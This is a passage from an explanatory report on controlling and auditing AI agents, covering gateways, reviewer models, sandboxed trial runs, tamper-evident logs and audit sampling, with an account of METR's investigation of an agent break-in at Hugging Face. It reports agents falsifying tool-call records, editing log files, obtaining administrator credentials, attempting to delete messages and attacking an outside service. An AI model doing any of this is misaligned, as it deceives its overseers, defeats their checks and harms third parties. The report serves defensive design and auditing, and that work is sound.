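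A reviewer model is also slower than a rule. When Yang had a model review every action that AgentTrust's rules hadn't blocked, misses fell from 5.4% to 0.8%, but false alarms rose from 2.3% to 9.0%. The median time also rose, to about 1.5 seconds. That delay is harmless before a refund but noticeable for an agent that makes several calls a second.

### Running the command before deciding

The reviewers above judge the text of a call, which sometimes doesn't show what the call will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of "make clean", a standard command for removing temporary files before a program is rebuilt. A file in the project determines what it deletes, so the same command can remove the temporary files in one project and the source code and whole version history in another.

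The Caper system first runs each command in a sandbox without network access and hides the command's output from the agent. It then gives a reviewer model a short report on what the command changed, which protected files it read and which connections it attempted. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

On the 102 tasks with hidden harm, 7.8% ended in harm with Caper and 62.7% with Claude Code's auto mode, which Wu and colleagues ran with an OpenAI model as its reviewer. Each task also had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Caper blocked 1.0% of the twins, while the same reviewer without the report blocked 61.8%. So the reviewer was strict enough without the report, but it had no way to distinguish the harmful tasks from the harmless ones. The gap in harm rates was smaller on 682 more varied tasks,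 where 6.7% ended in harm with Caper and 14.8% with auto mode.

The reviewer took a median of 3.2 seconds to decide, about as long as without the report, and the trial run added half a second to each approved command. But the method works only for effects that the system can undo. Payments and emails can't be undone, so the gateway has to gather evidence beforehand, by looking up the order or the recipient, and confirm the effect afterwards. Wu and colleagues also didn't test attackers who know about Caper and write programs that do harm only after the trial run.

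### People who approve nearly everything

Before auto mode, Claude Code's users had to approve most commands themselves. They approved 93% of these requests in an earlier Anthropic count, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands were probably fine. To test for carelessness, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, once in each session, replaced the text of an approval request with an obviously dangerous command.

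The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated prompts. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment. Developers would presumably take more care with their own systems, but they would have to catch several times as many of these commands to match auto mode.

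Users also find ways to see fewer approval requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips the permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff let Codex run any command that begins with "python", which can do almost anything on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, a Codex user can approve an action once or take the shortcut that worried Saltzer and Schroeder and approve that type of action for the whole session.

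Human approval can still be useful. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of single requests. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. The shop's supervisor is also much better placed to judge a request than a developer facing the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, because the supervisor gets only a few refund requests a day, each with the order and the complaint attached. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

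Someone has to be there to answer a request for approval. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes scheduled runs that nobody watches. If an action in such a run needs a person's approval, the run waits until someone opens the session.

The figures for the five kinds of decider come from different tests, so small differences between the rows mean nothing.

| Decider | Time per call | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless work stopped | Typical failure |
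|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules (AgentTrust) | 0.2 ms | 5.4% | 2.3% of actions | A danger that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Rules with memory (AgentTrust) | 1.7 ms | Unknown for sequences | Unknown for sequences | A sequence that nobody listed |
| Data-flow limits (CaMeL) | A short program, plus calls to a second model | No comparable figure | At least 17 of 97 tasks | Blocking harmless use of outside data |
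| Reviewer model (Claude Code) | 1 to 3 s for similar reviewers | 17% of 52 real cases, 11% in the tester study | 0.4% of calls | Mistaking a remark for permission |
| Human | Seconds, or hours if nobody is there | 86% in the tester study | Unknown | Approving out of habit |

### Rules that a monitor cannot enforce

Better rules or a better reviewer model would improve many of these figures, but a monitor that can only watch a run and stop it cannot enforce some rules. Fred Schneider, a computer scientist, identified these rules in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). Such a monitor has information only about what has happened so far, so it can justify stopping a run only if the rule is already broken or the next step is certain to break it.

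The monitor can enforce a rule only if every run that breaks it does so after a finite number of steps, and no later step can undo the violation. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. "No refund above €500" is a safety property because once the agent has paid a €600 refund, nothing it does later can undo the violation. "No refund without an order number" is another.

This excludes any rule that something must eventually happen. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's agent that must resolve or escalate to a specialist every incident ticket it opens. However long a ticket has been open, the agent might still close it in the next step, so the monitor can never determine that the rule has been broken. If the team sets a four-hour deadline, the monitor can detect a violation as soon as the deadline passes. But stopping the agent then leaves the ticket open,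 so the monitor has to alert someone who will deal with it.

CaMeLoT gets around the limit by examining the plan before the run begins. It maps every path the program could take and checks that each path that opens a ticket also resolves or escalates it. If a path doesn't, CaMeLoT describes the fault to the planning model, which tries again. In a test with seven such rules and one unsafe plan for each, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to show what CaMeL can't express, so the score doesn't measure how often the difference matters. The method also needs an agent that commits to a plan in advance, and it can't guarantee that the ticket system will accept a planned request to close a ticket.

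Schneider's result also implies that a monitor watching one run can't enforce rules about several runs taken together. For example, the shop might forbid its agent from treating customers differently because of their nationality. Finding a violation requires comparing how the agent treated similar customers across the records of many runs, because a single refused refund doesn't break the rule. Limits on information flow have the same form, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the agent would have written if the secret had been different. CaMeL restricts any value that comes from a protected source, which is a stricter rule that a monitor can check. This is one reason it also blocks harmless messages.

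A rule can pass Schneider's test and still be hard to enforce. "Never refund a fraudulent claim" is a safety property because the violation happens at the moment of payment, but the monitor would still need some way to recognise fraud.

### Allowed calls that are still wrong

A refund, like the payment of a forged invoice, can meet every condition of the rule and still be a mistake, for instance because the customer lied about the lamp being broken. A gateway can still give useful protection despite such mistakes.

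The usual reply is that a gateway doesn't have to recognise every bad call if it limits the damage they can do. Under the refund rule, an agent that is wrong about every customer all day can lose at most €1,000, apart from what a supervisor approves. Narrow permissions also leave fewer actions to review. In the OpenAI example, the sandbox handled 9,280 of 10,000 actions without review. If too many routine actions still need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends adjusting the boundary first, for instance by giving the agent a folder for temporary files, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve a constant stream of requests.

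The reply is sound where a firm can express the possible loss as a limit, such as an amount of money or a list of recipients. It is weaker where the valuable things are inside the boundary, because a sandbox that protects the rest of the company from a coding agent doesn't protect the code the agent is working on. Wu and colleagues left auto-review out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tests happened inside the project folder, where Codex's default settings wouldn't have triggered a review.

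Narrowing what the agent may do also has a drawback if calls that would have been refused go to a person for approval instead. If the shop lowered its limit from €100 to €20 and sent every larger refund to the supervisor, she would soon face as many requests as the developers in Anthropic's study and might start approving them the same way. The shop would do better to let the agent pay small refunds without asking, up to a lower daily total, and send her only the few large ones.

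A firm has to rely on being able to undo harm inside the boundary. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit project files without review because version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file, makes the edits easy to inspect. But the "make clean" command in Wu and colleagues' example deleted the version history along with the source code. So at least one copy has to be stored where the agent has no permission to change it.

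## Keeping records that an auditor can rely on

Records, like code, need a copy that the agent can't change. An auditor can draw conclusions from last month's runs only if the record contains every action the agents took and nobody has altered it since. If the shop's support agent has a second route to the payment service, even a perfectly preserved gateway log omits every refund that went that way. A log of every refund is still weak evidence if the agent, or an employee hiding a mistake, can edit it.

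In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) examined the March 2026 source code of OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents. OpenClaw kept its log in an ordinary folder, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete entries.

### What to record about each action

Ge recommends recording the arguments, the result, the time and the agent's identity for every tool call. For the shop's €40 refund, those records would show what the agent did, but not whom it acted for or why the gateway allowed the refund. A fuller record might look like this.

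| Field | Example | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 4,117 | Whether entries are missing |
| Time | 10:05:12, from the gateway's clock | The order of events |
| Agent and model | Support agent, with the model's version | Which runs a faulty model affected |
| Acting for | The support employee's account | Who was responsible |
| Run and instruction | Run 883, with the text of the ticket | Whether the action served the task |
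| Tool and arguments | Refund tool, order number, €40 | What the agent asked for |
| Decision and rule | Allowed under support-refunds, version 3 | Whether the gateway applied the rule correctly |
| Result | Accepted, with a reference number | Whether the payment service's own log agrees |
| Written reasoning | The model's text before the call | What the agent was trying to do |

The rule's version matters because firms change their rules. Oswal and Cadeddu make each record point to the definition in force at the time, and nobody can edit that definition later. Otherwise, an auditor would judge refunds made in March by limits set in June.

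Leaving out the time of each action creates a lot of work later. The records that OpenAI gave METR after the Hugging Face break-in had approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR had to estimate these from timestamps that the agents happened to see, for instance in a website's reply. In about 139,000 tests of the method, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. METR adds that these tests over-represented stretches of the record with many known times.

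An outsider can't judge how far an agent strayed from its instructions without seeing them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report on the attack omits the specific prompt the company's researchers gave the agents. METR describes the instructions only in general terms.

An agent's written reasoning can expose tampering, though it takes up space and some firms won't keep it. At least 20% of the agents METR examined showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, but METR found no evidence that any of them falsified their reasoning. OpenAI likewise found that its models wrote very openly about such attempts. METR isn't sure why, but one possible explanation is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning. If so, a model trained differently might be less open.

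### A hash chain with three entries

A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect changes to its entries, though it doesn't prevent them. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a tiny change in the text gives a very different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

A hash chain calculates each log entry's code from the entry and the previous entry's code. Real hash functions are too complicated to work out by hand, so this toy version for three refunds multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the refund in euros and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 0.

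| Entry | Refund | Calculation | Code | Code if entry 2 becomes €80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €40 | 7 × 0 + 40 = 40 | 040 | 040 |
| 2 | €180 | 7 × 40 + 180 = 460 | 460 | 360 |
| 3 | €25 | 7 × 460 + 25 = 3,245 | 245 | 545 |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 from €180 to €80 and leaves the codes alone. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 360 where the log has 460. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate the code of entry 2 and of every entry after it, which a computer can do in moments. The chain is then consistent again, but it ends in 545. An auditor who wrote down 245 beforehand will notice. (The toy function is easy to fool, because adding €1,000 to the last refund leaves its code unchanged. A real hash function has no known weakness of this kind.)

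So the chain protects the log only if someone keeps an earlier code where the forger can't change it. Deleting entry 3, the last one, leaves a valid chain that ends in 460, and the auditor can detect the deletion only by having noted the earlier code, 245. A firm should send the latest code to its auditor at fixed intervals. If it sends the code once a day, a forger can rewrite that day's entries until the next code is sent.

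Oswal and Cadeddu also sign each entry with a secret key that never leaves a separate key-management service. A customer can export the records and check them with an independent tool, without relying on the vendor's systems. They concede that an operator with access to both the database and the signing service could still rewrite the history and sign it again. The design can't prevent this, but anyone who had kept an earlier export could prove it.

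### Checking one entry without reading the rest

To check a single entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to recalculate every code from that entry to one she already holds. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, avoid this with a Merkle tree. For a log of eight entries, the tree starts with the code of each entry. The log hashes these codes in pairs (1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on) to get four codes, hashes those in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two together to get one, called the root. A change to any entry changes the root.

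Suppose the auditor holds the root and wants to check entry 3. The firm sends her the entry and the three codes marked with a star.

```
                  root
                /      \
             1–4        5–8 *
            /    \
        1–2 *     3–4
                 /    \
                3      4 *
```

She hashes entry 3, combines the result with the code of entry 4, then with the code for 1–2, then with the code for 5–8. If the final result matches her root, the entry is the one that was in the log when the firm sent her that root. Doubling the length of the log adds one code to the proof. For a firm whose agents take 80,000 actions a day, checking one of a day's actions takes at most 17 codes. In Crosby and Wallach's comparison of the two designs, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one entry is present in a log of 80 million, while their tree needs 3 kilobytes.

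An auditor can also use the tree to check that entries have only been added to a log. An auditor with Monday's root and Friday's root can ask for a short proof that Friday's log still contains all of Monday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. If a firm has several auditors, they should compare roots, because a dishonest firm could otherwise show them different logs.

This suits an auditor who examines a sample, because she can choose the entry numbers herself and the firm has to produce exactly those entries without showing her the others. However, she can't sample an action that has no entry.

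### False entries and missing entries

A tamper-evident log preserves false entries as well as true ones. If a payment service reports a refund of €40 but pays €400, the log will keep showing €40. If an agent bypasses the gateway, the log will have no entry for what it did, but every proof of the log's integrity will still succeed.

Even an export of genuine entries may be incomplete. Oswal and Cadeddu say an export should state which period it covers and whether it includes every entry from that period. If the software can't determine whether any are missing, it should report the export as incomplete. They admit that their own software once got this wrong.

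The first step in guarding against false and missing entries should be to have a gateway on a separate machine write the log, using an account the agent can't access. Ge suggests sending the entries on to write-once storage, which blocks changes and deletions until a set date. Ge's test version was weaker because it wrote to local files that the program could only add to.

The OpenAI runs suggest that it helps to record agents' actions through a separate mechanism. Agents often edited log files they could reach, but METR explains that this did not affect the records it received, because a different mechanism had written them. Many of the agents realised this.

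A separate gateway can record exactly what an agent requested, but it depends on the tool to report the result. If the tool runs on a machine that the agent has taken over, the reported result could be false, so the auditor needs a second source to check it.

### Matching the agent's log against the tools' logs

The shop's payment service keeps its own list of refunds. The shop can match this list with the gateway's log by reference number, as an accountant checks a company's books against its bank statement.

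| Gateway's log | Payment service's log | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No. 501, €40 | No. 501, €40 | The logs agree |
| No. 502, €90 | No entry | The refund failed, or the log entry is false |
| No entry | No. 777, €60 | Somebody reached the service without using the gateway |
| No. 503, €25 | No. 503, €250 | A fault in the tool, or a falsified record |

Refund 777 is the most worrying, because nobody could have found it by reading the agent's records. Oswal and Cadeddu propose a similar comparison for finding agents that a firm doesn't know it has. They would compare the firm's code, its running programs and the credentials it has issued, and list whatever appears in only one of them. A running program with a credential that appears nowhere in the code is a bigger concern than an agent that someone wrote but never started. They have built this as a separate tool but haven't yet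 added it to their running system.

METR used the same idea to test whether its records of the Hugging Face break-in were complete. The agents' messages to each other had survived on OpenAI's package service, separately from the records of their runs. METR drew 100 of these messages at random and had an AI model search the run records for the action that wrote each one. The model found the action for 93 messages, only the agent for six, and neither for one.

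METR concluded that the agents in its data had produced well over 95% of the messages on the message board, but that the data contained only a bit over 90% of their activity there. The figures differ because some records broke off early and others lost a stretch when an agent's environment restarted. One agent later found two of its lost messages and wrote in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. One of the 100 messages tested couldn't be traced to any agent in the data, so the true share of messages from agents in the data could be as low as about 95%, which makes "well over" slightly generous. The test also couldn't find agents that had never posted a message.

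Matching works only if nobody has tampered with the other log either. By 13 July, agents had obtained administrator credentials for the system that stored the messages, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until 20 July. METR found agents that had tried to delete messages but none that had succeeded. It thinks significant changes are unlikely but can't rule them out, which an earlier copy would have let it do.

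### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the break-in with Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. By the end they had the agents' messages to each other and about 1,300 records of runs, which included written reasoning. Many records were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

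Three people couldn't read all this, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These AI readers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of records. The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one run, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, but the reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

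GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. METR didn't catch the model lying in its analysis but isn't confident it would have noticed. Using another developer's models as readers would at least have avoided asking a model to report on copies of itself. METR still thinks the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI readers.

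OpenAI chose the records, and the selection changed between visits.

| Visit | Records available | How OpenAI selected them |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | By searching for signs of the intrusion |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | As before |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | By adding the runs that had used the main message board |

On the second visit, METR took 15 messages about the attack and could find who wrote them in its records for only three. It had already asked for broader data on 3 August but had no power to demand it, and OpenAI had preferred to continue with the existing set because collecting more would take considerable time. In its next draft, on 7 August, METR therefore warned that most of the attack was probably missing from its records. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages, estimated from the results that METR had roughly 30% of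 the records of the attack, and invited it back to see a fuller set.

With 285 records, METR couldn't tell how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was, or whether a name on the message board always belonged to the same agent. It had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, but the fuller records showed that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had directed much of the others' work. With these records, METR could also trace nearly every message to its author and work out how the agents' large joint projects had developed.

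METR also learned only on the third visit that some agents had falsified records of their tool calls. The wider data doesn't fully explain this discovery, because METR had also added a search specifically for tampering after its earlier search for deception missed the falsified calls. If the original 285 records contained such calls at the same rate as the full set, METR already had about 20 of them. An auditor who gets more data should therefore also check whether a better search would have found the problem in the old data.

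Some limits remained. OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini gives it as 7–13 July. This made little practical difference because almost all the records dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI replaced the package service on 6 July, and messages on the old one were no longer visible. METR saw only one record from before that date and had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing from the earlier days. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and response.

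OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also says that it depends on good relations with AI companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns influenced some of its decisions about drafting and cuts, although it stands by its findings.

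### Whether the two reports contradict each other

METR found that at least 96 of the records it examined, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, which don't match what happened. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but the true number is probably higher, because its search missed some cases it knew about from elsewhere. OpenAI writes in its report, published the same day, that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of tool use affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

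The reports agree about changes made after the fact. METR found no agent that had managed to edit earlier entries in the records it received. METR's 7% consists of calls that agents falsified as they happened, so those entries were wrong from the start. If OpenAI meant only that nobody had changed existing entries, its statement is compatible with METR's.

They are also compatible as far as this test's grading is concerned. METR understands that OpenAI never used the records of the runs for grading, so a false entry couldn't have changed a grade.

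Whether the 96 cases contradict OpenAI's statement about its monitors depends on which log the monitors read, and neither report settles that. METR's records came from OpenAI, and METR guesses that a model checking for cheating would have used records like them. If the monitors read those same records, the cases contradict the statement, unless OpenAI considers small tests too trivial to count. If the monitors read a separate log that shows what really ran, METR's account and OpenAI's statement can both be true.

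OpenAI probably knew about METR's finding when it published its own report. On 19 August, a week before both reports appeared, METR sent OpenAI a draft that included the results of the third visit. A separate log or a narrow meaning of "affected" is therefore a more likely explanation than an oversight. OpenAI could resolve the question by comparing a few of the 96 records with the log its monitors use.

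### Legal duties to log and to be audited

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. The requirement would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that summarises supply contracts.

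Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

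These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through its Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the *National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

None of the three articles requires a hash chain or a regular outside audit. A provider could meet the six-month minimum with a log that its own administrators can edit. Senate Bill 315 in the US state of Illinois covers independent audits of AI developers. How much such an audit can establish will depend on who selects the records, whether the auditor may test them for gaps, and what the company may remove from the published report. METR had to negotiate the same details with OpenAI.

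### Keeping records long enough, and deleting them

Agents' records contain a lot of sensitive material. The refund record includes a customer's name and complaint, and the record of the hijacked contract run includes the stolen credentials. Copying all this into a central log lets an attacker find it all in one place. Firms should replace passwords and access tokens with a placeholder before writing an entry, and limit who can read the rest.

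Oswal and Cadeddu go further when an agent attempts a kind of action that their gateway has no definition for. Nobody has yet decided which of the action's arguments are sensitive, so the list of these attempts stores the arguments' names but not their values. The list has only one row for each kind of action, because an agent that keeps retrying could otherwise make it grow without limit. An auditor can learn from the list that agents tried something new, but not exactly what they tried each time.

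EU data protection law allows a firm to keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for its purpose. This seems to conflict with a log from which nobody can remove anything, and even more with write-once storage. A firm can avoid most of the conflict by storing the sensitive content separately. The permanent log then holds only a hash computed from the content and a long random number. When the retention period ends, the firm deletes the content and the random number. The auditor can still verify the hash chain or tree and see that an entry existed, but nobody can recover the customer's name. If the hash didn't include the random number, anyone could hash a list of likely names and look for a match.

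A firm can also use deletion to remove embarrassing entries. Crosby and Wallach designed their tree so that the operator can delete old entries under an agreed rule, such as "refunds older than a year", and prove that it deleted nothing else.

How long to keep records depends largely on how long problems take to be discovered. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, 69 days later. Had OpenAI deleted its records after 30 days, it would have lost its earliest records of the incident. The EU's six months would have been enough in this case, but perhaps not for a forged invoice that is discovered only when the firm closes its annual accounts. Storage is seldom the main obstacle. At 10 kilobytes per action, 80,000 actions a day add up to about 146 gigabytes in six months,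 although records that contain whole web pages need far more.

### Visiting auditors and embedded evaluators

METR arrived 16 days after the attack ended. By then, OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so METR couldn't question it. METR also had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems. It had to ask for each dataset, and it spent much of its first two visits finding out what it had been given. An embedded evaluator, an outsider who works permanently inside a company with standing access to its systems, would avoid many of these problems. They would already know what the company logs and could copy records before anyone replaced a server.

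Embedded evaluators might also see warnings in time to object. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents using the package service as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. According to OpenAI, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. An embedded evaluator who received the same alert could have questioned that advice. But OpenAI's own staff misjudged the alert, so an outside evaluator might have done the same.

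A visiting auditor can stay independent more easily than an embedded evaluator. METR worried about its relations with AI companies after only six days on site, and an evaluator who spends years among the same colleagues will find it harder to write an unwelcome report. Financial auditing partly addresses this problem through rotation. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must be replaced after five years. AI companies could also rotate embedded evaluators, though each new one would need time to learn the systems.

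A visit also has a fixed end and usually produces a report, while an embedded evaluator's concerns may be discussed only in internal meetings. The evaluator therefore needs a right to publish, or at least to report to someone outside the company. They must also be able to choose records without asking permission, since an evaluator who depends on the company's selection can miss as much as METR did with its 285 records.

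Embedding also makes tamper-evident logs more useful. A company could send the root of its log to the evaluator every hour, and the evaluator could pass it on to an outside organisation. An auditor who visited months later could then check the log against those roots, so neither the company nor its agents could have rewritten more than the latest hour unnoticed.

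## How much a random sample of runs can establish

Even a complete and unaltered log is useful only if somebody reads it, and a small team can't read 10,000 runs a day. An auditor can instead draw runs at random from the full list, called the sampling frame. She can then calculate how likely she is to find harm, and how much harm there could still be if she finds none.

### The chance of finding at least one harmful run

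Let r be the share of runs that are harmful and s the reviewer's detection rate, meaning the probability that the reviewer recognises the harm in a harmful run in the sample. A randomly chosen run is then both harmful and recognised as such with probability rs. The reviewer finds no harmful runs in a sample of n with probability (1 − rs)ⁿ, and so finds at least one with probability 1 − (1 − rs)ⁿ.

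At the firm with 10 harmful runs among its daily 10,000, r is 0.1%.

| Runs in the sample | Chance of a find, perfect reviewer (s = 1) | Chance of a find, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 55% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 91% |
| 3,750 | 98% | 95% |

If one in every 1,000 runs is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 runs will contain one harmful run on average. More than a third of such samples will contain none, while others will contain two or more.

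The formula leaves out the total number of runs, a simplification that is accurate as long as the sample is a small part of the log. (If the auditor took 3,000 of a single day's 10,000 runs, a perfect reviewer's chance would be 97% instead of 95%.) Financial auditors work on the same basis. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish regulator's edition of the international standard on audit sampling, describes the effect of population size on sample size as negligible for large populations.

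A firm that says it reviews 2% of its runs has said little about what it can detect. With 1,000 runs a day, it reads 20 of them. If 0.1% of runs are harmful, those 20 include a harmful run on only one day in fifty. With a million runs a day, it reads 20,000, which are practically certain to include several harmful ones.

### What a clean sample still allows

An auditor often finds no harmful runs in her sample and then needs to know how high the harmful rate could still be. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. With a perfect reviewer and n sampled runs, that rate r satisfies (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

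If the auditor finds no harmful run among 3,000, the rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or 10 harmful runs a day at the example firm. If the reviewer misses a fifth of harmful runs, this limit rises to 3/(0.8 × 3,000), or 0.125%. At a rate above the limit, the auditor would probably have found at least one harmful run, but the true rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero.

If the sample contains harmful runs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 for one harmful run, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three. Finding one harmful run in a sample of 3,000 gives an estimate of about 3 a day at the firm, but is compatible with up to 16.

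Auditors use the same arithmetic, but they usually tolerate much higher rates. The PCAOB, which oversees audits of US-listed companies, gives an example in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, in which the auditor can tolerate deviations from a required procedure in 5% of cases. If a sample of 60 contains no deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a higher rate is acceptably low. The arithmetic above gives the same limit, since 3/60 is 5%. If the sample contains two or more deviations, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high. By the figures above, two in 60 would be compatible with a rate of about 10%.

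For the example firm, 5% would mean 500 harmful runs a day. Auditors can accept such a rate because a deviation is often harmless. As the PCAOB points out, a payment with no evidence of approval may still be proper. But a run that leaks credentials has already done harm. If 0.1% of runs are harmful, the auditors' sample of 60 has only about a 6% chance of including at least one.

### How long the first catch takes

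A firm that samples continuously also wants to know how much harm will happen before it first catches a harmful run. If it reviews 1% of runs and s is 0.8, it catches each harmful run with probability 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. On average, the first one it catches is therefore the 125th (1/0.008). With 10 harmful runs a day, that takes about 12 days, plus the time it takes to review the run.

| Share of runs reviewed | First harmful run caught, on average | Average delay | Delay exceeded one time in twenty |
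|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 125th | 12 days | 37 days |
| 2% | 63rd | 6 days | 19 days |
| 10% | 13th | 30 hours | 4 days |
| 100% | 1st or 2nd | 3 hours | 5 hours |

Whether a 12-day delay is acceptable depends on the harm. If each harmful run mistakenly refunds €40, the firm loses about €5,000 before it notices, which may be less than the cost of reading more runs. If each one leaks a customer's password, 125 leaks are far too many.

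With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the firm investigates about 12 false alarms before its first real case, and by then its staff may expect every flag to be a mistake. Reading more runs wouldn't improve this ratio, because false alarms and real catches would increase in proportion.

### Four ways the formulas go wrong

The formulas assume that every run has the same chance of selection. Some common ways of choosing runs violate this assumption, and the error can be large when harmful runs occur close together. Suppose a poisoned document circulates for one hour and causes all 70 of the week's harmful runs, so the average is still 10 a day. If the auditor draws 3,000 runs at random from the whole week, she has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful run. If she reads 3,000 consecutive runs, she covers about seven hours and has about a 5% chance of including any part of the hour when the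 harmful runs occurred. IAASA says that auditors can rarely use such blocks to draw conclusions about everything else, because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other.

Taking every 50th run from a random starting point is usually safe, but it fails if the log has a pattern that repeats every 50 runs. If agents work in batches of 50 runs and always make the payment last, the auditor will see either only payments or none.

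Reviewers' mistakes can also be correlated. The formula assumes that a reviewer model with s = 0.8 has an independent 20% chance of missing each harmful run. But the model might instead recognise four kinds of attack every time and never recognise a fifth. If all of this month's harmful runs come from one kind of attack, and each of the five kinds is equally likely, the model will recognise either all of the harmful runs it reviews or none of them. The chance of detection then can't exceed 80%, however many runs the auditor samples.

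Auditors call the risk of this type of mistake nonsampling risk, since it would remain even if they examined every item. The PCAOB's current wording, which an amendment will replace on 15 December 2026, is too optimistic for today's reviewer models in saying that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. Claude Code's reviewer, for example, missed 17% of a small set of real dangerous actions. A firm can measure s by mixing known harmful runs into the reviewer's work, but the result applies only to the kinds of harm in those runs.

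A sample describes the version of the agent that produced the runs, and a new model, a rewritten prompt or an extra tool may change the agent's behaviour. If the firm reads 100 runs a day and updates its agent every two weeks, it collects only 1,400 runs from each version. Even if all of them are clean and the reviewer makes no mistakes, the upper limit from the rule of three is still 0.21%, or 21 harmful runs a day. Adding last year's clean runs would lower the calculated limit without giving any direct evidence about the new version. The calculation also assumes that the agent doesn't behave differently when it expects an audit.

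Finally, the sampling frame may be incomplete, for instance because an agent paid refunds without using the gateway. The PCAOB notes that an auditor can't find missing accounting entries by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, she should start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the sales records. Similarly, she can look for unrecorded refunds by starting from the payment service's log.

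### Dividing the runs into groups

If the auditor has a good idea of where harm is likely, she can use stratified sampling, which means dividing the runs into groups, or strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. For example, if the firm can review 200 runs a day, it could group runs by what the agent has permission to do and divide the 200 reviews among the groups.

| Most serious thing the agent may do | Runs a day | Harmful runs expected | Simple random sample | Stratified sample |
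|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay money | 500 | 5 | 10 | 120 |
| Write to people outside the firm | 2,500 | 4 | 50 | 60 |
| Work on internal files | 7,000 | 1 | 140 | 20 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10 | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of including a harmful run | | | 18% | 77% |

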